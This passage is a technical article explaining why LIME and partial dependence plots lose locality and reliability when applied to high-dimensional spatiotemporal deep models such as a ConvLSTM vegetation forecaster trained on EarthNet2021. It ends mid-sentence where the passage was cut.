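# Why perturbation-based and partial-dependence explanations break down for high-dimensional spatiotemporal deep models

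## Spatiotemporal models, LIME and partial dependence

A spatiotemporal model is a neural network whose input, and often whose output, is a sequence of maps, images or sensor readings ordered in space and time. Such networks forecast storms, floods and crop growth. Suppose one forecasts vegetation from satellite images and weather data, and we want to know how rainfall affects its forecast. Nobody can read the answer from the network's weights, so the usual approach is to change the rainfall data and see how the forecast changes.

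Such a deliberate change is called a perturbation, and two of the best-known explanation methods depend on it. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction by perturbing its input many times. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction varies as one input variable changes. Both methods work best when the input has fairly few parts that can change separately, like the columns of a table. A sequence of weather maps has far more parts, and their values change together.

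### The EarthNet2021 forecaster

The vegetation example is a real one. Requena-Mesa, Benson and colleagues (2021), in *EarthNet2021*, assembled a public dataset of some 32,000 samples from Central and Western Europe. Each sample covers a square of land 2.56 km on a side. It holds 30 satellite images taken five days apart, an elevation map, and five daily weather variables: rainfall, sea-level pressure, and the minimum, mean and maximum temperature. A model receives the first 10 images along with the weather for the whole 150 days, and has to produce the remaining 20 images. Future weather is therefore an input. (The dataset supplies the weather that actually occurred, where a real user would need a forecast.)

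In 2022 Diaconu, Saha and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Weather Data for Earth Surface Forecasting*, trained a convolutional LSTM (ConvLSTM) on these data. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward; the convolutional version stores that memory as maps and updates each point from its neighbours. Their model has four layers and only about 200,000 parameters. At each step it takes one satellite image, the elevation map and the current weather maps, and outputs the next image. After the last real image, it uses its own previous output instead. The predicted red (R) and near-infrared (NIR) bands give the normalized difference vegetation index, NDVI = (NIR − R)/(NIR + R), which is high over dense green vegetation.

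Diaconu and colleagues tested how changes in rainfall affected their own model's forecasts. They randomly raised or lowered the rainfall so that the daily average shifted by a chosen amount, left the other variables unchanged, and scored the forecasts against the actual satellite images. The true rainfall gave the best score, 0.326 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell to 0.319 with 0.8 mm less rain a day and to 0.299 with 3 mm more. In the scene they illustrate, the model predicted greener vegetation for some crops under heavier rain, and the gap between the scenarios widened towards the end of the forecast.

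So the network uses rainfall, but the scores don't show which weeks of rain matter or whether the response would be the same in another scene or a hotter summer.

*Forecasting Earth Surface Change in Embedding Space* (2026) lists transformers, diffusion models and video generators among the successors to those earlier forecasting models. Researchers are still asking much the same question. *From Surface Forecasting to Observability Forecasting* (2026) reports how a model that predicts the cloud-free share of a satellite image responded to wetter, drier, warmer and cooler weather. Its predictions shifted coherently, but only by a few thousandths.

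How large is the input that such a test alters? Diaconu and colleagues averaged the weather over five-day periods and stretched it to the 128 × 128 grid of the images. Verma and Saha (2024), in *Cluster-Segregate-Perturb (CSP)*, who retrained the same model, accordingly write each weather variable as a block of 30 × 128 × 128 numbers. Five variables make

$$5 \times 30 \times 128 \times 128 = 2{,}457{,}600$$

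numbers. This is the nominal dimension of the weather input: how many values a perturbation could in principle alter one at a time.

Nearly all the weather values in an EarthNet2021 sample are close to being copies of others. The underlying weather record has a grid spacing of 11.1 km, more than four times the width of a scene, so at any moment one rainfall value applies to practically the whole scene. Verma and Saha use this when they sort their samples by weather, averaging each map to one value. This leaves a series of 30 numbers for each of five variables, or 150 in all. These numbers carry most of the information, and 150 is a fair estimate of the effective dimension. It may even be too high, since three of the five series record temperature on the same days.

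The nominal and effective dimensions differ here by a factor of 16,384. The nominal dimension matters because the network accepts any setting of the 2,457,600 numbers, including a rainfall map that jumps from drought to downpour between neighbouring 20-metre cells, which is unlike anything in the training data. The effective dimension matters because a person who wants an explanation has only about 150 meaningful quantities to ask about. This reduction applies only to weather over a small area. The ten satellite images in the same sample hold another 655,360 numbers, which do differ from field to field.

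### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME to explain the predictions of any classifier or regressor. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers that cited it by January 2025. LIME is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single input. If it does, one can fit a simple model there and interpret that instead.

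LIME explains one number at a time. The ConvLSTM outputs 20 four-band images, which contain over 1.3 million numbers, so the user first has to reduce them to one number, such as the mean NDVI of the last predicted image. We write $f(x)$ for this number when the input is $x$. LIME then works as follows.

1. Divide $x$ into $d$ regions, groups of neighbouring pixels, grid cells or time steps that LIME keeps or replaces as a unit. In photographs these are superpixels, patches of similar colour. In a rainfall series they might be six blocks of five time steps.
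2. Draw $n$ random masks. A mask $z_i$ is a list of $d$ zeros and ones, in which 1 keeps a region and 0 replaces it. The replacement value might be zero, a mean, noise or a patch from another sample. Each mask yields a perturbed copy $\tilde{x}_i$ of the input.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the predictions $f(\tilde{x}_i)$.
4. Give each copy a weight $\pi_i$ that shrinks with its distance from the original.
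5. Fit a linear model that predicts $f(\tilde{x}_i)$ from the mask, counting errors on heavily weighted copies more.

The fit in the last step minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( f(\tilde{x}_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j^2 .$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the attribution of region $j$, a score for how much that region contributed to the prediction. The $\lambda$ term discourages large coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues state the objective more generally, as a loss plus a penalty on the simple model's complexity, and in practice they limit how many regions can have nonzero coefficients.

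Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set down what the image software does by default. It draws 1,000 masks, keeps each region with probability one half, and fills a replaced region with that region's own mean colour. (The 2016 paper samples differently: it first draws the number of regions to keep, uniformly, and then chooses which ones.) If a mask replaces $s_i$ of the $d$ regions, the copy's weight is

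$$\pi_i = \exp\!\left( -\frac{\big(1 - \sqrt{1 - s_i/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2} \right), \qquad \nu = 0.25 .$$

In this formula, the weight depends only on the share of regions replaced, not on which regions they are or how much the pixels change.

The coefficients have a plain meaning in one limiting case. When $\nu$ is very large, every copy counts equally, and Garreau and Mardaoui prove that with enough samples $\beta_j$ approaches

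$$2\big(\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde{x}) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(\tilde{x})]\big).$$

Because each region is kept half the time, the coefficient for region $j$ equals the average prediction with that region present minus the average with it replaced. The coefficient therefore depends on the choice of replacement. Garreau and Mardaoui note that an important region can get a coefficient near zero if its replacement resembles it.

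Weather maps have that problem. Filling a patch of a rainfall map with the patch's own mean changes almost nothing, because rainfall hardly varies across the scene. The attributions are therefore near zero however strongly the forecast depends on rain. Replacing blocks of time steps with a different value would avoid this, and zero is a common choice. But EarthNet2021 stores its weather in rescaled units. By the conversion formulas that Verma and Saha give, zero stands for no rain, which is ordinary, but also for a temperature of −50 °C and a sea-level pressure of 900 hPa, which is found in the eye of a violent tropical cyclone.

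Ribeiro and colleagues ask that an explanation be locally faithful, meaning that it matches the model's behaviour near the input in question. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model computes, whether or not the model is right about the world. Ribeiro and colleagues don't guarantee local faithfulness, because a model may be strongly nonlinear even close to the input, in which case no linear model will fit it well. Some behaviour also can't be explained with any choice of image regions. In their example, a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which the presence or absence of patches can't explain because the tint covers the whole picture.

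### Partial dependence and ICE curves

LIME is a local method, in that it explains one prediction. Partial dependence summarises a model over a whole dataset. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced it as a way to look inside models with many inputs by plotting one or two at a time. Take every sample, overwrite variable $j$ with the same value $v$, leave the rest of the sample alone, and average the predictions. In the compact notation of Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, with $x_i^{v,j}$ for sample $i$ after the overwriting,

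$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(x_i^{v,j}\big).$$

Repeating this for a range of values $v$ gives a curve. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed to skip the averaging and plot one curve per sample, the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve:

$$\mathrm{ICE}_{i,j}(v) = f\big(x_i^{v,j}\big).$$

The partial dependence curve is exactly the mean of the ICE curves.

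An invented model with two inputs illustrates the arithmetic. It predicts NDVI as 0.50 + 0.006 × rain × (temperature − 15), with rain in millimetres a day and temperature in degrees Celsius. The dataset has three scenes. Predictions for the actual rainfall are in bold.

| Scene | Temperature | Observed rain | Prediction at rain = 0 | Prediction at rain = 2 | Prediction at rain = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
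| A | 10 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.44 | **0.38** |
| B | 20 | 2 | 0.50 | **0.56** | 0.62 |
| C | 25 | 0 | **0.50** | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Partial dependence | | | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Each scene's row is an ICE curve, and the bottom row is their average. The average rises with rain, but in the cool scene A more rain lowers the prediction. Goldstein and colleagues built a starker example from 1,000 simulated samples, in which one variable raised or lowered the outcome depending on the sign of another. The two slopes cancelled in the partial dependence curve, which made the variable appear to have no meaningful effect, while the ICE curves showed both slopes. Friedman had already cautioned that the average is a useful summary only when the variable's effect does not depend too strongly on the other inputs.

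Six of the nine predictions in the table are for scenes that nobody observed, because the method creates such inputs by design. On a real dataset such as EarthNet2021, computing a curve with seven values over the 23,904 training samples takes 167,328 forecasts, and at least six in every seven use altered samples.

Rainfall in EarthNet2021 is a block of 491,520 numbers, and the partial dependence on any one of them, which covers a 20-metre cell over five days, would be of little interest. Before applying the formula, the analyst therefore also has to choose a rule for varying the whole block with a single parameter. For example, setting every value to $v$ gives the model constant rain everywhere, while adding the same amount to every value keeps the observed pattern but makes it wetter.

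### Where the training data lie

A network learns from samples drawn from a probability distribution called the training distribution. The people who build the dataset determine much of this distribution. Requena-Mesa and colleagues favoured images with few clouds and balanced them as far as they could across starting months and between north and south. Their samples still come mostly from May to October, and none covers a northern winter, possibly because their filter mistook snow for cloud.

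An off-distribution input, also called off-manifold or out-of-distribution, is one that is very improbable under the training distribution. One example is a week at −50 °C in a French wheat field. An input can also be off-distribution when its values are ordinary individually but strange in combination. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy status. A method that shuffles pregnancy status without regard to gender evaluates the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. A real scene can also be off-distribution if the training dataset has few or no scenes like it, as with a snow-covered Norwegian field for a model trained on EarthNet2021.

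Coverage is how densely the training samples fill the part of the input space where somebody queries the model. High-dimensional spaces are hard to fill. If we record each weather value only as high or low, 15 values allow 32,768 combinations, which already exceeds the number of training samples, and 150 values allow about $10^{45}$. Real weather never produces most of these combinations, so coverage is better than the counts suggest, but it does produce some that the training set lacks. Hooker and Mentch attribute the misleading results of partial dependence and related methods to queries in regions with little or no data, where the prediction depends on how the learning method extrapolates.

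A network turns each input into internal vectors, and the space of these vectors is its latent space. In the ConvLSTM, each of the first three layers turns a time step into 32 maps, or 524,288 numbers. Later layers receive only those numbers, so coverage matters in the latent space as well as in the input space.

### What the model computes and how the world works

How rainfall affects a model's forecast is a different question from how rainfall affects vegetation, but people easily mistake an answer to the first for an answer to the second. Diaconu and colleagues suggest using experiments with altered weather to study how each weather variable influences the land surface. This works only if the network has learned that influence correctly.

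The toy table shows that the answers can differ even before plants are considered. Overwriting the rain in every scene raises the average prediction from 0.50 to 0.58 as rain goes from 0 to 4 mm a day. If we instead look at each scene only under the rain it really had, scene A is the only one at 4 mm a day, and its prediction of 0.38 is the lowest of the three. Scene A is also the coolest, so its low prediction reflects both rain and temperature.

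Friedman considered both kinds of average. With $w$ for all the other inputs, they are

$$\int f(v, w)\, p(w)\, dw \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int f(v, w)\, p(w \mid v)\, dw .$$

The left expression is partial dependence. It pairs $v$ with other inputs drawn without regard to $v$. Filling in missing parts of an input the same way is called marginal replacement. The right expression pairs $v$ only with inputs that occur alongside it, which corresponds to conditional replacement. Friedman preferred the marginal average because the conditional one reflects associations among the inputs as well as the model's dependence on $v$. If the model is the sum of a rainfall term and a term for all the other inputs, the marginal average recovers the rainfall term up to a constant, while the conditional average generally does so only when rainfall is independent of the other inputs.

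The same dispute arises over Shapley values, which use game theory to divide a prediction among its inputs. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither marginal nor conditional replacement is right in general, since marginal replacement is true to the model and conditional replacement is true to the data. They tested both on problems in credit risk and biological discovery, and a different one worked better in each. According to *ExplainerPFN* (2026), marginal replacement routinely evaluates combinations that never arise in practice, while conditional replacement inherits any errors in the estimated conditional distribution.

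An explanation can be true to the data without showing what rain does to plants. The causal effect of rain is what would follow if something outside the system changed the rainfall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, points out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that these are causal only under assumptions that papers rarely state and data even more rarely satisfy. In the vegetation case, the network learned from weather in which rain, cloud and temperature change together, so it may have attributed an effect of cool days to rain. An explanation that reports this describes the model accurately but would mislead an agronomist.

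### The three-part argument

Verma and Saha wrote their paper with the ConvLSTM in mind. In their introduction, they say that LIME and partial dependence both have limitations on land surface models, and they use partial dependence as the example in the argument that follows. They then propose a method that perturbs real samples within groups of similar weather.

Partial dependence relies on simple artificial samples, which are easy to produce when an input is a row in a table. Land surface models need weather data that unfold over time, and Verma and Saha regard this dependence on time as the main challenge. Natural-looking spatiotemporal data are hard to generate in high dimensions.

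They argue that generating more samples does not solve the problem because of the curse of dimensionality. A space grows so fast as it gains dimensions that any feasible number of samples leaves it almost empty.

Verma and Saha argue that even if someone manages to produce sequences that look natural, the model's output on them may be unreliable when its training data held no similar patterns. They call this a common problem for complex models with a high-dimensional latent space, where the model's approximation of the distribution is "often sparse and hard to locate". For example, a wet, cool spring could look realistic to a meteorologist but fall in a part of that space where the network learned very little.

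## Why LIME's samples stop being local as the number of regions grows

LIME is subject to the curse of dimensionality even though it needs only samples close to one input, not samples that cover the whole input space. It gets some close samples when the input is divided into ten regions, but practically none when there are a few hundred.

### How much of the input survives

The default image software keeps each of the $d$ regions with probability one half, so the number kept in each copy follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $d$ coin tosses. The share kept averages one half, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{d})$, which is 16 percentage points for 10 regions but only 3.5 for 200.

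Suppose we call a copy "near" if it keeps at least 90% of the regions. The chance of drawing one is

$$2^{-d} \sum_{i \le 0.1 d} \binom{d}{i},$$

where $i$ counts the replaced regions. With 10 regions, 11 of the 1,024 possible masks qualify, or about 1%, so LIME's default 1,000 copies include about eleven near ones. With 50 regions the chance is 2 in a billion, and with 200 it is 1 in $10^{33}$. Almost every copy is then an input with about half of its content missing. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, picture the copies as a kind of hypersphere around the original, with almost nothing near the centre.

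The distances are large in pixel terms too. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) measured how far LIME's copies lie from the original image on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The typical distance was about 0.7 times the length of the original's pixel vector. Blacking out half of an image would give about the same ratio, since $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$.

This part of the problem comes from LIME's software, not its basic idea. The scheme that Ribeiro and colleagues described in 2016 draws the number of regions to keep uniformly, so about one copy in ten would be near the original, regardless of the total number of regions.

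### What the distance weights do

LIME gives closer copies more weight, which could in principle make up for their scarcity. The LIME code uses the formula that Garreau and Mardaoui give, $\sqrt{\exp(-D^2/\nu^2)}$, where $D$ is the cosine distance between a copy's mask and a mask of all ones, and $\nu = 0.25$ is the kernel width. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries*, which adapts LIME to time series, uses the same square root. Papers sometimes leave out the root, as Rashid and colleagues do. Omitting it lowers the weight of a copy that keeps half of its regions from 0.50 to 0.25.

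An intact copy has weight 1, and a copy that keeps 90% of its regions has weight 0.98. The table shows the weights that the code's formula gives to the copies LIME actually draws. The last two columns cover at least 95% of these copies.

| Regions | Chance of keeping at least 90% | Share of regions kept | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 93 | 20–80% | 0.09–0.91 |
| 50 | 2 in a billion | 36–64% | 0.28–0.73 |
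| 200 | 1 in $10^{33}$ | 43–57% | 0.39–0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1 in $10^{1600}$ | 49–51% | 0.49–0.52 |

With 200 regions, LIME gives a near copy about twice the weight of a copy that keeps half the regions, but offsetting the scarcity of near copies would take a ratio of roughly $10^{33}$. Weighting therefore raises the average number of regions kept only from 100 to about 100.8. The software includes the unaltered original among the 1,000 copies, but it accounts for only about 0.2% of the total weight.

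Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, trace the problem to a general property of distances. As the number of dimensions grows, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest one, so weights based on distance can no longer distinguish near points from far ones. In their example, a credit-scoring model with 100 variables, LIME gave many variables low coefficients and rated almost all of them equally important.

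Somebody with a weather series might instead use LIME's version for tables. According to LIME's documentation, its class for recurrent networks turns every variable at every time step into a column, so the 30 steps and five weather variables of EarthNet2021 would make 150 columns. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that the software then divides the range of each column into four bins, picks a bin at random for every column, and measures closeness by how many columns land in the same bin as the original.

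A typical copy thus matches the original in only a quarter of its columns. The default kernel width is $0.75\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of columns, so a typical copy's weight stays at about 0.51 however many columns there are. With 150 columns, at least 95% of the weights lie between 0.48 and 0.55, so the copies are again weighted almost equally.

### What the coefficients measure instead

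LIME still returns a coefficient for each region. With many regions the default weights are almost equal, so each coefficient should be close to Garreau and Mardaoui's limit for equal weights, which is the average prediction with the region present minus the average with it replaced. Both averages are taken over copies that lack a random half of the other regions, so neither measures how the model behaves near the original input.

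This difference can be much smaller than the local effect. Suppose a hypothetical network outputs 1 if it finds an unbroken band of rain across $p$ regions and 0 otherwise, and replaced regions have no rain. Replacing any one of these regions in the original input drops the prediction from 1 to 0. In LIME's copies, though, a region makes a difference only if the mask keeps the other $p-1$. The probability of that is $1/2^{p-1}$, which is also the region's coefficient. Garreau and Mardaoui derive this result for simple shape detectors and reproduce it in runs on an image of a handwritten digit.

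A band inside one region gets a coefficient of 1. If it crosses four regions, each gets 0.125, and if it crosses ten, each gets 0.002. With ten regions, only about one in 1,000 random masks keeps the whole band, so the fit has very few samples that contain it. Real networks rarely require the whole band, and their responses to half-masked inputs vary. But spatiotemporal models are built to detect patterns that move, and a moving pattern touches new regions at every time step.

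Distant copies can also introduce model behaviour that is irrelevant to the input being explained. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) considers a model that uses two variables when a third is negative and a different pair when it is positive. If the third variable is negative, changing the second pair has no effect on the prediction, but many of the perturbed copies flip the sign and make the model use that pair. A vegetation model that used rainfall only above a certain temperature would have this structure. The paper shows that both LIME and Shapley values can credit variables that are irrelevant at the input, even when the variables are independent and the computation is exact.

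Garreau and von Luxburg prove that tabular LIME gives a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any variable the model never uses. The misplaced credit in Amoukou and Brunel's example goes instead to variables that affect the model's output for other inputs.

### Fading explanations and stratified sampling

Rashid and colleagues show the effect of more regions on a single photograph of a hyena, which a standard image classifier (ResNet50) recognised with 99.46% probability. They divided the picture into 50, 100, 150 and 200 regions and averaged ten LIME runs of 1,000 copies for each division. With 50 regions, some parts of the picture stood out on the heat map as more important than others. As the number of regions rose, the coefficients shrank and became more alike, until no part stood out.

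Two measures describe this. The coefficient of variation of the attributions, $\mathrm{CV}(\beta)$, is their standard deviation divided by their mean. A value near zero means that all regions score about the same. Range coverage, $\mathrm{RC}(Y)$, is the gap between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the predictions on the copies, divided by the prediction for the original. A value near zero means that the model gives almost the same output for every copy, so a linear fit has almost no variation to explain.

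On 150 ImageNet photographs, very uniform attributions went together with low range coverage, but only for some images. Where predictions still varied enough under random half-masking, ordinary LIME produced a usable map even with 200 regions. So whether an explanation becomes very uniform depends on how the model responds to half-masked images as well as on the number of regions.

Their repair changes how LIME draws the masks. For each copy, it picks a probability $q$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then keeps each region with probability $q$. This makes every count of surviving regions, from 0 to $d$, equally likely. The method is a form of stratified sampling, with each count as a stratum, and closely resembles the scheme in the 2016 paper. With many regions and the default kernel, this change alone would restore a good deal of locality, since about a fifth of the total weight would fall on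 copies that keep at least 90% of their regions.

But Rashid and colleagues want an unbiased estimate of the same regression as before. They therefore multiply the weight of a copy that keeps $i$ regions by

$$(d+1)\binom{d}{i} 2^{-d},$$

which undoes the oversampling. With 200 regions, this factor is about 11 for a copy that keeps 100 and $2 \times 10^{-31}$ for one that keeps 180. The near copies are in the sample again, but they count for practically nothing.

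Stratified sampling produced clearer maps. In the hyena picture it marked roughly the same spot for every number of regions, and across the 150 images both range coverage and the variation among coefficients improved. But these measures are not easy to interpret. Range coverage ignores the weights, so it will usually rise once the sample includes nearly intact copies. The variation among coefficients reflects both real differences between regions and random error, which the adjustment increases. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 adjusted copies of a 200-region image carry about as much information as 125 equally weighted ones. The clearer maps can hardly be due to better locality, which Rashid and colleagues leave to future work.

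### Kernels that are too narrow

If the default kernel is too wide, narrowing it does not make the explanation local, because the kernel only weights the copies LIME has already drawn, and none of those are near the original input.

Tan and colleagues analyse such a case, where the weighting formula uses the Euclidean distance between masks and a width of 0.25. The square of this distance is the number of replaced regions, so each replaced region multiplies a copy's weight by $e^{-16}$, or about $10^{-7}$. With only 20 regions, a copy with half its regions replaced has a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and the chance of drawing a copy with at most one region replaced is 2 in 100,000. Nearly all the weights are therefore close to zero, so the penalty on large coefficients outweighs the data and pushes every attribution towards zero.

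They tested this by running LIME on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds. To compare two runs, they took the 20 highest-scoring regions from each and computed the Jaccard index, the number of regions in both lists divided by the number in either. It averaged about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies. The linear model's $R^2$, the share of the variation in predictions that it explains, was close to zero. Removing the distance weights made the results more stable.

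Tan and colleagues correctly call 0.25 LIME's default width, but the image software pairs it with cosine distance. The vanishing weights come from using Euclidean distance instead, and the instability they measured probably does too. If a user selects Euclidean distance, which the code offers as an option, and leaves the width at 0.25, a copy of a 200-region input with half its regions kept gets a weight of about $10^{-347}$, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. Xplique, another explanation library, uses Euclidean distance by default and sets the width to 45.

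Tan and colleagues propose a better remedy, which is to draw local copies from the start. One version of their method keeps each region with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width, and weights all copies equally. They prove that this version has the same limit as LIME with their kernel, and they report stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies.

The width still has to be chosen carefully. At 0.25 the formula keeps a region with probability 0.9999999, so 1,000 copies of a 200-region input would contain about 0.02 replaced regions in total. Explanations from identical copies will agree from run to run but provide little information, which may account for some of the stability reported at that width. A width of about 0.67 keeps 90% of the regions on average, which is closer to the usual meaning of "local".

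Knab and colleagues note in their survey that more local sampling can be less efficient. LIME can estimate a region's effect most precisely when half of the copies keep that region and half replace it. If only a tenth replace it, LIME needs about 2.8 times as many copies for the same precision, assuming that the predictions scatter equally in both cases. The predictions may well scatter less close to the original, which would reduce the number of extra copies needed.

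### How many model runs it takes

Even with reasonable weights, two LIME runs on the same input can rank the regions differently, because each draws its own masks. Ordinary regression theory indicates when to expect this. If all copies have equal weight, the ratio between the size of a typical coefficient and its sampling error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{1-R^2} \cdot \frac{n-d}{d}},$$

where $n$ is the number of copies. Suppose the linear model explains 20% of the variation in the predictions. With 1,000 copies, the ratio is 2.2 for 50 regions but only 1 for 200. At that point a typical coefficient is no larger than its error, and much of the ranking is noise. When there are more regions than copies, the data alone no longer determine the coefficients, and the penalty has to settle the rest.

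Visani and colleagues propose two indices to detect such instability, calculated from repeated runs. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected variables that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index uses confidence intervals to check whether the coefficients of the same variable agree across runs. These indices are useful for detecting noise, which a single run can't reveal, but they don't detect a lack of locality. In the rain-band example with four regions, a very large number of copies would give 0.125 on every run, although the effect near the input is 1.

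Theory gives only loose guidance on how many samples are enough. The number that Garreau and Mardaoui prove sufficient grows as $d^7$, and they describe the guarantee as quite poor for large $d$. Tan and colleagues prove a bound for LIME that grows exponentially with $d$ and one for their own method that grows only polynomially. They conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples, but the comparison doesn't show this because both bounds are on the number of samples that is sufficient, not the number that is necessary.

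The number of regions grows quickly when they extend through time as well as space. Halving their length in both spatial directions and in time gives eight times as many. If we divide each of the ten satellite images in an EarthNet2021 sample into an 8 × 8 grid and treat each cell in each image as a separate region, we get 640 regions. At five model runs per region, it takes 3,200 forecasts to explain a single number, such as the mean NDVI of the last image.

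Researchers anticipated this when they first considered LIME for video. *Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs* (2019) pointed out that LIME, already slow, becomes slower on networks with temporal inputs because they usually take longer per run. The review *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* (2019) warned that the instability image segmentation causes in LIME would carry over to any three-dimensional segmentation of a video.

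### LIME on video

The five runs per region come from *REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024), which adapted LIME and five other methods to video. The study divided each clip into about 200 regions that extend through space and time, and drew 1,000 masks. It blurred the hidden regions because black patches kept the networks from identifying the action, whichever region was hidden. It tested the methods on three action-recognition networks and three datasets, with 30 correctly classified videos from each dataset.

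LIME did best on two of the measures here, which suggests that it is still useful with 200 regions. The deletion measure removes regions from highest attribution to lowest and records how fast the network's confidence falls. The insertion measure starts from a fully blurred video and restores regions in the same order. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. LIME's deletion scores were up to 31% lower than those of other methods, and its insertion scores were up to 30% higher.

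This is real evidence that LIME's ranking contains information about the network. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is local. Both measures run through every stage from an intact video to a completely blurred one, and they use the same blur as the explanations. A score that averages over half-blurred videos is well suited to predicting what the network will do on other partly blurred videos. None of the methods did well at locating the action: the highest-scoring point fell inside the annotated box at most 53% of the time. (A network may of course rely on the background, in which case a faithful explanation would also miss the box.)

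Designs that need less computation can lose information about motion or the order of events. In earlier work, Gaya-Morey and colleagues perturbed space and time separately and merged the two explanations, which reduces 49 patches and 8 time segments from 392 regions to 57. The results were worse for videos with more change over time, as one would expect, since separate scores for each place and each moment can't represent a moving object. *STAA* (2024) applies LIME to individual frames taken at regular intervals, so the amount of computation depends on how many frames the user selects. Its LIME explanations concern decisions about single frames, so they can't show whether a model depends on the order of events.

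### Coarser regions

A defender of LIME could answer most of these objections by using fewer regions. A rainfall series divided into six blocks of five time steps has only 64 possible masks, so a user can run the model on all of them and remove the sampling noise. Seven of the 64 masks replace at most one block. This is a sensible design for a question like "did the rain in the first month matter?"

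LIME gives all the time steps in a block the same score, so the explanation can't distinguish a dry week from a wet one that follows it in the same block. If early rain in a block raises the predicted NDVI and later rain lowers it, the two effects may cancel, leaving a score near zero even though the model is very sensitive to that period.

Using coarse regions doesn't make the samples local in the sense that LIME needs either. In EarthNet2021, a block of five time steps covers 25 days of weather. With six blocks, even the altered copy closest to the original replaces one whole block, including 25 days of rain. With 150 separate values, the smallest possible change is a single value, but a random mask almost never changes so little.

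## Partial dependence when the inputs are correlated fields and series

Partial dependence assumes that the average prediction after overwriting one variable shows that variable's effect. When the inputs are correlated, this holds only if the model also predicts well for combinations of inputs that never occurred in the data. LIME's trouble with locality does not affect partial dependence, because the method does not need samples near any one input.

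### Why correlated inputs force a model to extrapolate

Suppose two inputs rise and fall together. The training samples then lie in a narrow band along the diagonal, and none of them pairs a high value of one input with a low value of the other. Partial dependence creates such pairs when it overwrites one input with a high value in every sample. The model then has to extrapolate beyond the data, which Hooker and Mentch identify as the problem. Partial dependence is therefore safe if the inputs are independent, because the new pairs then resemble the old ones, or if the model extrapolates well. Neither condition holds for a flexible model with correlated inputs.

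The same goes for permutation importance, a related method that shuffles one variable's values among the samples and measures how much the model's error grows. Hooker and Mentch tested it on simulated data with a known answer. Ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, determined the outcome:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

All inputs were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. In each simulation, Hooker and Mentch trained random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 units, and linear models on 2,000 samples. They then averaged the rankings over all simulations.

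Without correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the inputs correctly, including the tie among the first five. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. The linear models still ranked the inputs correctly. In a variant with smaller coefficients for $x_1$ and $x_2$, large samples removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but some remained when it was strong, even with 5,000 samples.

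Hooker and Mentch also prove that linear models escape the problem. If $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$ and least squares supplied the coefficients, then

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = C_j + \beta_j v,$$

where $C_j$ is a constant. Every ICE curve has the same slope $\beta_j$, and the expected permutation importance is $2\beta_j^2$ times the variable's sum of squared deviations from its mean. The correlation between inputs appears in none of these expressions. A linear model continues the same straight line into empty regions, so a query there gives the same slope as a query anywhere else. In the simulation this line was also the true one. Where the real relationship curves, a linear model will still produce a tidy partial dependence plot, but of the wrong shape.

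A smaller experiment tested how flexible models behave in the empty regions. The outcome was $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ had no influence but correlated with $x_1$ at 0.9. In the corner where $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high, each tree in a random forest can only predict an average of the data at one end of the band or the other. The forest's prediction therefore rises with $x_2$, which makes the irrelevant variable look important. Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 neural networks, and the networks' predictions varied much more from one to another away from the data than near it.

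A partial dependence curve for a spatiotemporal deep model comes from one trained network, and it does not show that a second, equally accurate network would have given a different curve. Retraining the network a few times and comparing the curves would expose this, although networks that agree can still all be wrong.

### From two columns to a map

Take two neighbouring cells on a weather map, with values in standard deviations from the mean, a normal distribution and a correlation of 0.95. If the neighbour is at −1, we expect the cell to be at −0.95, give or take a conditional standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.31$. Now partial dependence sets the cell to +2 and leaves the neighbour alone. The new value is

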